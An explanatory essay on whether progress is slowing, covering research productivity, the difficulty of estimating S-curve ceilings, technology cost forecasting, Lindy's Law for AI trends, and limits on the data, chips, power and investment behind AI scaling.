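If progress is slowing, it may be because people find the easy ideas first. Economists measure this with research productivity, the rate of technical improvement per unit of research effort. The best-known study is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists.

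Their most famous example is Moore's law. The number of components on a chip doubled about every two years in the early 1970s and was still doing so four decades later, but by then it took about 18 times as many researchers. If improvement is proportional to research effort, the original number of researchers would have needed 36 years for a doubling. Research productivity, measured as percentage growth per researcher, fell by about 6.5% a year from 1971 to 2014, halving roughly every ten years.

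The trend looked steady throughout that time, but a chart of chip density alone would not have shown that companies had to keep hiring to sustain it.

Whether ideas got harder to find depends partly on the units. In absolute terms, chip density grew about three-million-fold over those 43 years, so by the end each researcher added over 150,000 times as many components a year as in 1971. Bloom and his colleagues divide percentage growth by the number of researchers because, under standard growth theory, percentage growth should be constant. Jones and colleagues cite an objection by Alexey Guzey and others (2021) that the result depends on the measure chosen, and that many of the series, including US productivity, never grew exponentially.

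A simple equation helps to separate the two issues. Let R be research effort and c a constant:

dA/dt = cRA^φ

With φ = 1, a fixed number of researchers produces constant percentage growth. With φ = 0, they add the same amount each year, as in Philippon's straight line, so percentage growth falls even though each addition is no harder to invent than the last. With φ below zero, the amount they add each year also shrinks.

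Jones and colleagues think φ is close to zero for the economy as a whole. But if φ is zero, equal steps require constant research effort, and measured effort has risen a great deal. If the measurements are right, each step has become harder to achieve, and Bloom's conclusion still holds after the change of units. Jones and colleagues reply that official research spending covers only a fraction of innovation and that figures from before the Second World War are mostly missing. So the disagreement is largely about how much people invented outside laboratories, which nobody recorded.

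Falling research productivity also doesn't have to slow growth, and Roodman shows that growth can even accelerate. Suppose φ is 0.5 and research effort rises in proportion to A. When A quadruples, percentage growth per researcher halves, but there are four times as many researchers, so the overall growth rate doubles. Growth slows only if research effort rises too slowly to compensate.

That condition may be getting harder to meet. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Countries can still move a larger share of their people into research, but that share cannot exceed 100%. More countries can take up research, as China has, and AI might do some of it.

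### Slower growth without a ceiling

None of this shows that capability has a ceiling. Suppose progress comes in steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The steps keep shrinking, but the total eventually passes any number you choose, even if slowly (it takes about 675,000 steps to pass 14). If each step is instead half the previous one (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), the total never passes 2. To establish a ceiling from a trend, one must therefore show that the steps shrink fast enough for the total to converge, not just that they shrink or that percentage growth is falling.

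| Study | What it measures | What slows | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | World output | Nothing | None |
| Roodman | World output | Nothing in the model | None |
| Philippon | Productivity | Percentage growth | None |
| Bloom | Improvement per researcher | Research productivity | None |
| Huebner | Listed innovations per person | Innovations per person | Assumed in the bell curve |
| Modis | Gaps between milestones | Complexity added | Assumed in the logistic curve |

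American TFP fails even the weaker test, because by Philippon's main measure its increments have not shrunk. They do shrink somewhat in a version that credits the effects of better education to labour instead of TFP. In the euro area, productivity growth has slowed since the late 1990s even by the additive standard. That slowdown is real, but it would also appear if the euro area had merely been slow to adopt new technology.

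### Physical limits and economic value

The environmental scientist Vaclav Smil uses physics rather than curve fitting to argue for a ceiling. His book *Growth* (2019) traces the growth of things ranging from bacteria and sunflowers to cities and empires, and finds that most of them follow S-curves. According to *An uncertain growth* (Curtis, 2020), Smil thinks the planet's resources limit human activity much as light limits a sunflower, and that eroding soils and shrinking aquifers are signs of those limits.

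It is hard to dispute that physical output must level off, since a finite planet can't supply a growing tonnage of steel or grain for ever. People disagree about whether economic growth has to stop too. *The Paradoxical Malthusian* (Desrochers, 2020) quotes Smil's claim that "decoupling economic growth from energy and material inputs contradicts physical laws".

That claim is too strong. Physical laws limit how much work an engine can get from a litre of fuel, but not how much people will pay for what the engine does. People may pay more for a novel than for a blank notebook containing the same amount of paper. The economist Diane Coyle admires Smil's book, but in *Growth and civilisation* she thinks the shift towards less material-intensive products may have raised the limit on how large the economy can grow. Desrochers adds that people, unlike other organisms, trade and recombine materials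 in new ways, so the environmental effect of growth depends on how they handle materials as well as how much they use.

The evidence so far supports part of each position. American energy use has been flat since 2000 while the economy grew, so a large economy can grow for decades without using more energy at home. Worldwide, energy use has kept growing, but more slowly than output. Since the early 1950s, output has grown fourteenfold and energy use sixfold, so output per unit of energy rose by about 1.1% a year. If energy use stopped growing and that improvement continued, the world economy would still grow by about 1.1% a year.

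It is much less clear that this could go on indefinitely. After 1,000 years at 1.1%, each unit of energy would have to support over 50,000 times as much economic value as now. Better engines and insulation could provide only a small part of that, since their efficiency has physical limits. Nearly all of it would have to come from people valuing the same physical inputs more highly. The increase needed would be smaller if growth were additive. American TFP would take about 120 years to double from its 2026 level on Philippon's linear trend, and output per hour would rise 2.7-fold in that time, compared with nearly elevenfold at 2% annual growth.

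Measured output might grow steadily without products getting exponentially better. In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii proposes a model in which a constant number of new goods appears each year. Statisticians weight goods by what people currently spend on them, so new goods with fast-growing sales can keep measured growth steady while older ones fade. This weakens Smil's argument that output must stop growing when physical quantities do. It also makes steady output growth weaker evidence that human capability is growing at the same rate.

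Smil himself doubts that growth curves can show where a ceiling lies. Curtis describes one of his examples, an S-curve that earlier writers had fitted to Mozart's compositions. It implied that Mozart had used up 91% of his creativity when he died at 35, and that he had written 18 lost works as an infant. Smil fitted four other curves that matched the real compositions well. If Mozart had lived to 50, his total on those curves would have ranged from under 800 works to over 1,300.

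## Why an S-curve's ceiling is hard to estimate in advance

Smil's S-curves for Mozart all matched the same list of compositions but gave different estimates of how many more he would have written had he lived longer. The ceiling of any S-curve is hard to estimate while growth is still far below it, because curves with very different ceilings start out almost the same.

### Two curves with different ceilings

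Take two logistic curves that both start at 1 and have the same r, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000. When unlimited growth would have reached a level E, a logistic curve with ceiling K has reached

x = KE / (K − 1 + E)

The table uses r = 7% a year. The last two columns are for someone who watches the lower curve, knows r exactly, and calculates K from one measurement that is 3% too low or 3% too high.

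| Year | Unlimited growth | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | Estimated K, reading 3% low | Estimated K, reading 3% high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 5 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 55 | 412 |
| 43 | 20 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 84 | 122 |
| 56 | 50 | 33.6 | 47.7 | 91 | 110 |

In year 23 the curves are less than 4% apart, although one ceiling is ten times as high as the other. A reading 4% too high would match unlimited growth, so the observer would find no ceiling. By year 56, when the lower curve is a third of the way to its ceiling, a 3% error shifts the estimated ceiling by only about 10%.

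Real forecasters have a harder job because they don't know the growth rate r either. An exponential that grows by 6.8% a year instead of 7% stays within 1% of the lower curve for the first 23 years. More measurements help because random errors partly cancel out, but many real series contain errors far larger than 1%. When Modis, who fitted the milestone curves, updated an S-curve for American AIDS victims after ten years, he found that some of the old figures had changed by up to 80%.

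The ceiling matters much less for short forecasts. Extending that 6.8% exponential from year 23 gives a forecast that is 3% too high in year 33 and 35% too high in year 56.

### Errors in fitted ceilings

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) simulated S-curves with random errors and ran about 35,000 fits. They found that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence.

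Nobody can locate the halfway point of an S-curve without knowing its ceiling. A forecaster can only compare the data with the fitted ceiling, and if that is too low, the data seem to cover more of the curve than they do. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) warns that all fitting programs tend towards low ceilings. He therefore runs several fits that give the data points different weights and keeps the highest ceiling, "within reason". Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He replied, fairly, that this was within the expected error, but his remedy also depends on what each forecaster considers reasonable.

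Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, studied the Bass model, which marketing researchers use to forecast how many people will adopt a new product:

dN/dt = (p + qN/m)(m − N)

N is the number of adopters so far and m is the ceiling. People who haven't yet adopted do so at a rate p on their own, plus a rate that rises to q as there are more adopters to imitate. Researchers who estimated m from sales data often got a number close to the latest count of adopters, so the market looked nearly full whenever they made the estimate.

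Van den Bulte and Lilien refitted the Bass model to 12 innovations as they added later data. For every 10% rise in the number of adopters, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%. To test whether this was only because the markets were growing, they also simulated products that followed the model exactly, with a fixed ceiling, and the estimates drifted by about the same amount. In simulations that resembled typical marketing data, the fitted ceiling could be 20% too low and q, the imitation coefficient, 30% too high.

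The drift occurred because the data contained too little information to pin down all three parameters. Adding parameters made it worse in the six innovations tested. However, *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* finds drift in opposite directions depending on how the adoption curve is skewed.

The errors are much larger early in the curve. Wagenvoort, whose Oxford thesis found biases in the standard methods, simulated 10,000 series of 50 yearly observations for each stage of a logistic curve. He fitted them with non-linear least squares, the usual method, and with a method whose assumptions about random errors matched his simulation. The table shows the estimated ceilings as multiples of the true ceiling when the data end at 5% of it.

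| Method | Median estimate | Middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the errors | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.55 |
| Non-linear least squares | 0.7 | 0.2 to 20 |

With the matched method, the typical forecast puts the ceiling at less than half its true level and the inflection point seven years away instead of ten. The bias lasts until the data cover 30% to 40% of the curve. The usual method has a better median, but a quarter of its estimates are at least 20 times too high.

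If the latest readings happen to be low, a low ceiling fits them well. If they happen to be high, every very high ceiling fits about equally well, so the estimate can be almost arbitrarily high. Forecasters probably discard the absurd results, which would leave mostly the low ones.

The growth rate, r, is much easier to estimate than the ceiling. In Wagenvoort's simulations, the estimates of r were nearly unbiased at every stage, because the slope of even a short series is enough to estimate it.

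A curve that fits the existing data closely can still give an unreliable estimate of the ceiling. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* fits logistic curves to French COVID-19 cases from March 2020, early in the epidemic. R², which equals 1 for a perfect fit, was above 0.99 in every case. Yet the forecasts were highly sensitive to the last data point, and dropping recent days changed them more than dropping the earliest ones. The most recent figures contain most of the information about the ceiling, but in an epidemic they are often the least reliable.

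### Using other technologies to estimate the ceiling

If a technology's own data can't reveal its ceiling, technologies that have already levelled off might help. Wagenvoort and his co-authors collected the histories of 120 of these and found that most had a similar shape, close to

dx/dt = rx(1 − (x/K)^(2/3))

This equation differs from the logistic equation only in the exponent of 2/3, which moves the inflection point from 50% of the ceiling to about 46%. The forecasting method starts with the growth rates and random fluctuations typical of these technologies, then uses the new technology's data to work out how likely each possible ceiling is. This produces a range of forecasts instead of a single curve.

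Hindcasts that used only data from before a technology reached 5% of its eventual ceiling were typically within a factor of two of what followed, in some cases up to a century later. But this test was easier than real forecasting. The sample contains only technologies that reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling, so it leaves out those that stalled early or are still growing. The exponent also came from the complete histories, including the years the method was supposed to predict.

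Even with this method, the world's solar output could be anywhere from 0.3% to 14% of its eventual ceiling, so the highest plausible ceiling is nearly 50 times the lowest. Wind power's range is narrower, from 12% to 63%, because its growth has begun to slow. The next table gives the forecasts in trillion kilowatt-hours a year.

| Source | 2024 | 2050, median | 2050, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 1.9 | 80 | 13 to 470 |
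| Wind | just over 2 | 5 | 4 to 17 |

At the top of the model's range, solar power alone would supply nearly three times as much energy as the world used from all sources in 2025. The range extends that high because the model leaves out costs, storage and demand for electricity, and considering those factors can reasonably rule out the top. The bottom is harder to dismiss. It is almost seven times solar's 2024 output, and higher than the median of 7.7 trillion kilowatt-hours across 1,837 scenarios collected by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC.

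Wagenvoort also tried correcting an ordinary logistic fit. He simulated curves with the estimated growth rate and noise, measured how far the fitted ceilings fell below the true ones, and raised the original estimate to compensate. For solar power, this gave a capacity of about 9,000 gigawatts in 2030, compared with 6,700 in an IEA scenario designed to reach net-zero emissions. But real solar data are about five times as noisy as his main simulations, and the correction works less well with so much noise. He presents the result as an illustration.

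### How well simple extrapolation works

It may be better to extend the trend without estimating a ceiling. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested how well several formulas, given only earlier data, would have predicted the later costs of 62 products, including chemicals, computer hardware and solar panels.

Two simple formulas did best. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total units ever produced doubles. Under the generalised version of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law did slightly better, but the two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially too. Suppose production doubles every five years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%. Costs then fall by 20% every five years, which satisfies both laws. Nagy and colleagues dropped a formula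 combining the two laws because it fitted past data well but forecast badly.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that Wright's law made only slightly better forecasts than Moore's law. The two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so their agreement is not evidence that either is right.

A forecast is more useful with a good estimate of how wrong it might be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk. Each year it falls by a steady amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If s is the typical size of a shock, m the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and τ the number of years ahead, the variance of the error is

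s²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend. With m = 5, the typical error (the square root of the variance) is 1.1s after one year and 10s after twenty. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts, because years of unusually fast progress tended to follow one another. Once they allowed for that, the predicted spread of errors matched the actual spread well.

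Forecasters can thus extend a cost trend for up to 20 years and know roughly how much to trust the result. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed little sign of bias, but beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. If trends often bend, we would expect to see the first signs at these longer horizons.

This success may not carry over to other forecasts. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out. Both studies also concern costs, which can fall at a steady percentage rate for decades without hitting a fixed limit, whereas adoption is limited by the number of potential buyers.

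### Forecasts that failed in both directions

In 1920 the biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to US censuses from 1790 to 1910 and got a ceiling of 197 million people. The population in 1910 was 92 million, or 47% of that ceiling, so their data almost met Debecker and Modis's condition of covering half the curve. The forecast was very accurate for four decades, with the curve implying 149 million people in 1950 and the census counting 151 million.

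Then the baby boom raised the population to 179 million in 1960, when the curve implied 159 million. The population passed the supposed ceiling later that decade and is now above 340 million. The ceiling had moved, as it did for American oil. A better method of fitting the curve would not have corrected the forecast, because no one could tell from the censuses up to 1910 how many children Americans would have in the 1950s or how many immigrants would arrive later.

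Solar power has been the most persistent case of expecting a slowdown too early. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reproduces a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that compares forecasts from successive editions of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* with actual solar installations. The IEA repeatedly projected that the amount of capacity added each year would soon level off, but it kept growing. The essay points to the same error in UN projections of birth rates, which repeatedly showed falling rates stabilising soon, but the rates kept falling.

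Wagenvoort suggests that fitting bias may help explain the underestimates of solar power. It could explain those that came from fitted S-curves, but the IEA uses a detailed model of the energy system. The IEA's scenarios also assume particular government policies, so some of the error arose because governments later did more. Costs also fell faster than expected. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, describes a 2021 comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies. Both expert forecasts and those based on formulas, including Wright's and Moore's laws, tended to underestimate cost reductions.

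Henry Adams made the opposite mistake with energy. He extended the rate of progress since 1800 to predict unlimited power by 2000. If power from fuel had kept doubling every ten years, it would have grown about 1,000-fold during the twentieth century. At the long-run rate of 2.4% a year that Jarvis and colleagues estimated, energy use grew only elevenfold. Even if engines became three times as efficient, power from fuel would have grown only about 33-fold.

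Experts on nuclear power were also too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades these experts forecast American nuclear costs that were too low by a factor of about three. Costs were rising, so extending the trend would have been more accurate than expecting it to reverse.

### Lindy's Law and the age of a trend

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues against people who dismiss forecasts of AI progress because all exponentials eventually flatten. He uses Lindy's Law, the rule that an unexplained trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He also criticises a sigmoid that Wharton researchers fitted to METR's data.

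His 22% chance that the AI trend ends within two years follows from one assumption, that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Let f be the fraction of its life that has passed, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the trend has lasted t years so far, its total life is t/f. It ends within another s years if t/f is less than t + s, which means that f is greater than t/(t + s). The probability is therefore

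1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s)

With t = 7 and s = 2, this gives 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The trend has an even chance of lasting at least another t years, so t is the median remaining duration. The average is infinite because the formula gives enough probability to extremely long trends.

The result depends heavily on when the trend began:

| Trend began | Years so far | Ends within 2 years (%) | Lasts at least 10 more years (%) |
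|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 | 12.5 | 58 |
| 2017 | 9 | 18 | 47 |
| 2019 | 7 | 22 | 41 |
| 2024 | 2 | 50 | 17 |

All four dates are defensible. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and in 2017 researchers at Google published the design behind today's language models. Alexander himself calls 2019, the usual start of the "scaling era", somewhat arbitrary. Someone who thinks models trained to reason at length began a new trend in 2024 would put the chance of that trend ending within two years four times as high as someone who counts from 2012. Choosing between these dates requires deciding which changes in AI mattered, and that takes some of the understanding the rule is supposed to make unnecessary.

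The rule also doesn't predict how a trend will end. The 22% is the chance of any change in the trend's course within two years, including a speed-up, so the chance of a levelling-off in that time must be lower.

Past trends can't really test the rule either. American energy use per person grew from 1897 to 1973. Someone who applied Lindy's Law in 1907 would have expected ten more years of growth, but it continued for another 66. By 1963 the rule would have predicted another 66 years, and growth ended after ten. The rule's median guess is too short during the first half of any trend and too long during the second. These errors balance over the whole trend, whatever its length, but nobody can tell during a trend which half they are in.

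People also don't examine trends at random times, because they usually start arguing about whether growth can continue once it has become impressive or they think they can see it slowing.

Alexander argues that anyone who says AI will never reach some frightening level must either present a model of AI progress or explain why they reject Lindy's Law. This argument is stronger against people who are sure that progress is about to stop than against those who merely doubt that the trend will last long enough. If the frightening level is ten years away at the present rate, Lindy's Law with his own starting date implies only a 41% chance that the trend will last that long. A sceptic could accept the law and still think the trend is more likely than not to break first, though the break could also be an acceleration that reaches the level sooner.

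### What knowledge of causes adds

Information about causes can change such estimates a great deal. By 1956, American oil output had been growing since the first commercial well of 1859. Under Lindy's Law, it had a 13% chance of peaking by 1970, but Hubbert used an estimate of how much oil there was to predict a peak between 1965 and 1970. Alexander prefers this kind of knowledge where it exists. For the airspeed record, he thinks a good engineer could have worked out the top speed of a ramjet, and a good economist could have seen that no country would pay to develop its successor.

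Forecasts based on a cause also fail. Hubbert didn't foresee shale oil, and Britain stopped mining coal with most of it still underground. But a forecaster who has named a cause can watch for changes in it. Hubbert's curve assumed a fixed stock of recoverable oil, so forecasters who knew this had reason to stop using it once companies learned to get oil out of shale. Forecasters using Pearl and Reed's curve had no similar change to watch for, because its ceiling didn't represent a particular limit on births, land or food.

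Knowing what drives a trend also helps when the trend looks steady. Chip makers kept up Moore's law only by hiring ever more researchers, so anyone tracking those numbers could ask how much longer the hiring could continue.

Alexander points out that AI forecasters know how data centres work and what they cost to build, but not why larger models keep getting better or how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data. Forecasters can therefore estimate how long companies could keep expanding their computing power, but they have much less basis for estimating how much more capable the extra computing will make the models.

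## Limits on the data, chips, power and money that AI uses

AI companies build a language model by having it predict the next word, or part of a word, in huge amounts of text and adjusting it to reduce its errors. So far, larger models trained on more text with more computation have made better predictions. This growth requires data, chips, electricity and money, and for several years data looked likely to run short first.

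### Text as a fossil fuel

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, told an AI conference that training data is "the fossil fuel of AI". He argued that computing power keeps growing but data doesn't, because "we have but one internet". Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reports his conclusion that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from this data, is bound to end.

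The best-known estimate of how much text exists comes from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, updated 2024). They count text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. An English token is about 0.8 words.

| Text | Best estimate (trillion tokens) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Web pages that search engines index | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
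| Everything online, including private messages | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

Only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on, but a model can train on it several times. After adjusting for both, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable supply at the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a set of 15 trillion would reach 400 trillion in less than four years. Their median estimate for when all of the text would be in use was 2028, within a range of 2026 to 2032.

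Finding more text would hardly delay the date when it runs out. If the stock were ten times as large, training datasets growing 2.4-fold a year would use it up only 2.6 years later. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private messages and social media posts would add about a year and a half, but using them would greatly harm privacy. Companies could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing full time would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

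Unlike burning oil, training on a text doesn't use it up. Any number of companies can train on the same encyclopedia article and use it again for their next model. Hubbert's argument that production from a fixed stock must peak and then decline therefore doesn't apply to training data. Instead, the size of a training set levels off once it includes all the useful text.

Farmland before coal is a closer comparison for data, because it gave a harvest every year without running out, but the harvest could grow only slowly. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that text on the indexed web was growing by between 0% and 10% a year, while demand was growing by 140%. Training on the same text again also helps less each time. In research they cite, repetition could help a model at most as much as having 3 to 15 times as much text. The Decoder suggests that Sutskever was probably thinking of the knowledge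 in the data, which doesn't increase when someone copies a file.

### What companies used instead of more text

US oil companies got past Hubbert's peak by drilling in rock that his estimate had left out. AI companies have done something similar by changing what models learn from. Sutskever named AI agents, synthetic data and more computation at run time as possibilities.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This requires problems and a way to check the answers, but hardly any new human text. A model that reasons at run time writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more computation per question. OpenAI released its first models of this type in September 2024, three months before Sutskever's talk. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs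 to AI, reports in its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) that the best score on its capability index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models that don't reason this way.

Synthetic data, which is text that AI models write, is plentiful. OpenAI's models alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues call the evidence on its usefulness mixed. It works well where a program can verify the results, as in mathematics, programming and games. AlphaGeometry, for example, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from generated examples. But when models train repeatedly on unchecked output, their writing becomes more uniform and less realistic, although mixing in human text reduces the problem.

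So the shortage of text could still matter for skills that no program can grade, such as judging whether an essay is persuasive. It is hard to tell whether companies have already reached the limit, because several of the largest developers don't publish the size of their training sets. If they have, that did not stop overall progress.

### Chips

The amount of computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI. Most of this growth came from higher spending. Training costs rose 3.5-fold a year, while each dollar spent on chips bought 1.49 times as much performance as the year before. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the fivefold observed.

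The largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Epoch AI. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that a run using all the available text would take 100 times as many. If training runs grow fivefold a year, companies would reach that size just under three years after Grok 4's release, by mid-2028. This matches the median date Villalobos and colleagues forecast, but the two estimates aren't independent, because they also extrapolated from past growth in computing.

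The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the leading companies' use of them. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew sixfold in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power has roughly quadrupled each year, whereas the world total tripled in 2025. OpenAI could grow faster than the total because it started with a small share. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power.

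The two companies can't keep outgrowing the world total for long. If they have 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would then require spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year.

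Memory is already scarce. Nearly all the memory for AI systems in 2027 and 2028 has buyers, according to an analysis by the credit rating agency Moody's, described in Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. The research firm Gartner expects no significant relief from high prices before late 2027, and one of its analysts thinks they could last into 2030, Asianet Newsable's *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027, Says Gartner* reports. Amazon cited rising memory costs when it raised its 2026 investment budget from $200 billion to $220 billion, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*. Part of the growth in spending therefore goes to higher prices for the same hardware.

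### Electricity

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the New Carlisle site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first at about 1,037 megawatts (MW). The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Since mid-2024, the record capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

Construction plans suggest that this growth is about to slow. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 3,600 MW by the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI expects the largest site by then, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, to have 2,263 MW.

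Computing power per site shows the same gap. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months. At that rate, it would rise from the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips in November 2026 to 6 million in January 2028, but Epoch AI expects the largest site at that point, Meta's Hyperion, to have only 3.7 million. Epoch AI's list is incomplete and may be missing a larger site. But a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so anyone planning to beat these sites in early 2028 should already have started. Companies can also build more sites instead of larger ones.

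Connecting a site to the grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe, according to the Moody's analysis reported by Key4biz. Several American projects therefore plan to generate their own power, which avoids the wait for a connection but still requires turbines and fuel.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity for the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips. At that ratio, the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s sold worldwide by then would need about 22 GW, or 0.6% of the world's average electricity generation of about 3,600 GW. If computing power triples each year while chips become 40% more energy-efficient, AI's demand for power would grow 2.1-fold a year. By this rough calculation, it would reach a tenth of the world's electricity in 2029, enough for total supply to become a problem.

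Few people expect this. In 2025 the IEA projected that data centres of all kinds would use about 0.95 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 GW, or 3% of the electricity the world generates today. Either the growth of AI computing slows well before the end of the decade, or the IEA will have underestimated data centres' electricity use, as it underestimated solar power.

### How long spending can keep growing

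The four largest spenders, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta, invested $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). After their first-quarter results, their plans for 2026 totalled about $725 billion, up about 77% from 2025, according to Yahoo Finance's *'Magnificent 7' Earnings Rush Reveals AI Spending Surge* (2026). Most of this money pays for data centres and chips, though Amazon's figure also includes warehouses.

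World output is about $120 trillion a year, so a tenth of it is $12 trillion. With growth of 77% a year, the number of years until spending reaches that level is

ln(12/0.725) / ln(1.77) = 4.9

If world output grows by 5% a year in dollars, the time until AI investment reaches a tenth of it rises to 5.4 years. Nobody knows what share of output the world would be willing to invest in AI, but the share makes little difference to the timing. With output held constant, a limit of a fifth instead of a tenth adds only 1.2 years, and investment would equal all of world output after nine years. Growth of 77% a year therefore has to end by the early 2030s, unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster than it ever has.

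Companies would have trouble financing it much sooner. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies invested $496.7 billion and earned $498 billion in cash from their businesses, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish news report. In the same period a year earlier, they had $144 billion left over after investing. Since then, their investment had grown by 93% and the cash they earned by 24%.

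If cash keeps growing by 24% a year and investment by 77%, the four companies will need about $460 billion from lenders and shareholders in 2027 and $1.25 trillion in 2028. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet already plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares and that Meta is considering raising $95 billion. Moody's thinks that most of the large companies can take on more debt but that higher financing costs could eventually limit their spending.

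Investors have become less patient. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its third-quarter results, partly because of slow growth in its search business. Demand has been strong so far. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, and Microsoft's finance chief said customers still wanted more computing than the company could supply. Microsoft spent less than analysts had predicted because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

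In all the forecasts for 2027, spending grows more slowly than in 2026. The next table compares the average analyst estimate from Fortune (2026), the Moody's figures, the research firm TrendForce's figures from Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, and the bank UBS's figures from Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*. The forecasts cover different sets of companies, so only their growth rates are comparable.

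| Forecast | Who it covers | 2026 ($ billion) | 2027 ($ billion) | Growth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' average | The four largest | 724 | nearly 950 | 31 |
| Moody's | Six US companies | over 800 | over 1,000 | about 25 |
| TrendForce | Nine US and Chinese companies | 957 | over 1,500 | 60 |
| UBS | AI investment in total | 1,000 | 1,400 | 40 |

UBS expects only $1.5 trillion in 2028, a rise of 7%. The analysts' average dates from July, and forecasters have repeatedly raised their figures. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four companies' own plans for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion by October. He thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027, up about 37%.

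Spending is unlikely to collapse quickly, since much of it is under contract. Moody's counts $2.8 trillion in commitments by the five largest companies, most of which doesn't appear in their debt. The total includes about $1 trillion for data centre leases that haven't started yet. These contracts would also make a sudden stop more expensive.

### What slower inputs would do to capability

Computing power keeps growing even if spending levels off, because companies keep most of the chips they already have and the new ones get better. In the next table, spending follows UBS's forecast to 2028 and then stays flat. The table starts from the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, two thirds of them in that year. It assumes that a dollar continues to buy 1.49 times as much performance each year, and it ignores chips that wear out.

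| Year | Growth in spending (%) | New chips, compared with the year before | Total computing power, compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | | 2.5 times | 2.7 times |
| 2027 | 40 | 2.1 times | 2.3 times |
| 2028 | 7 | 1.6 times | 1.9 times |
| 2029 | 0 | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |

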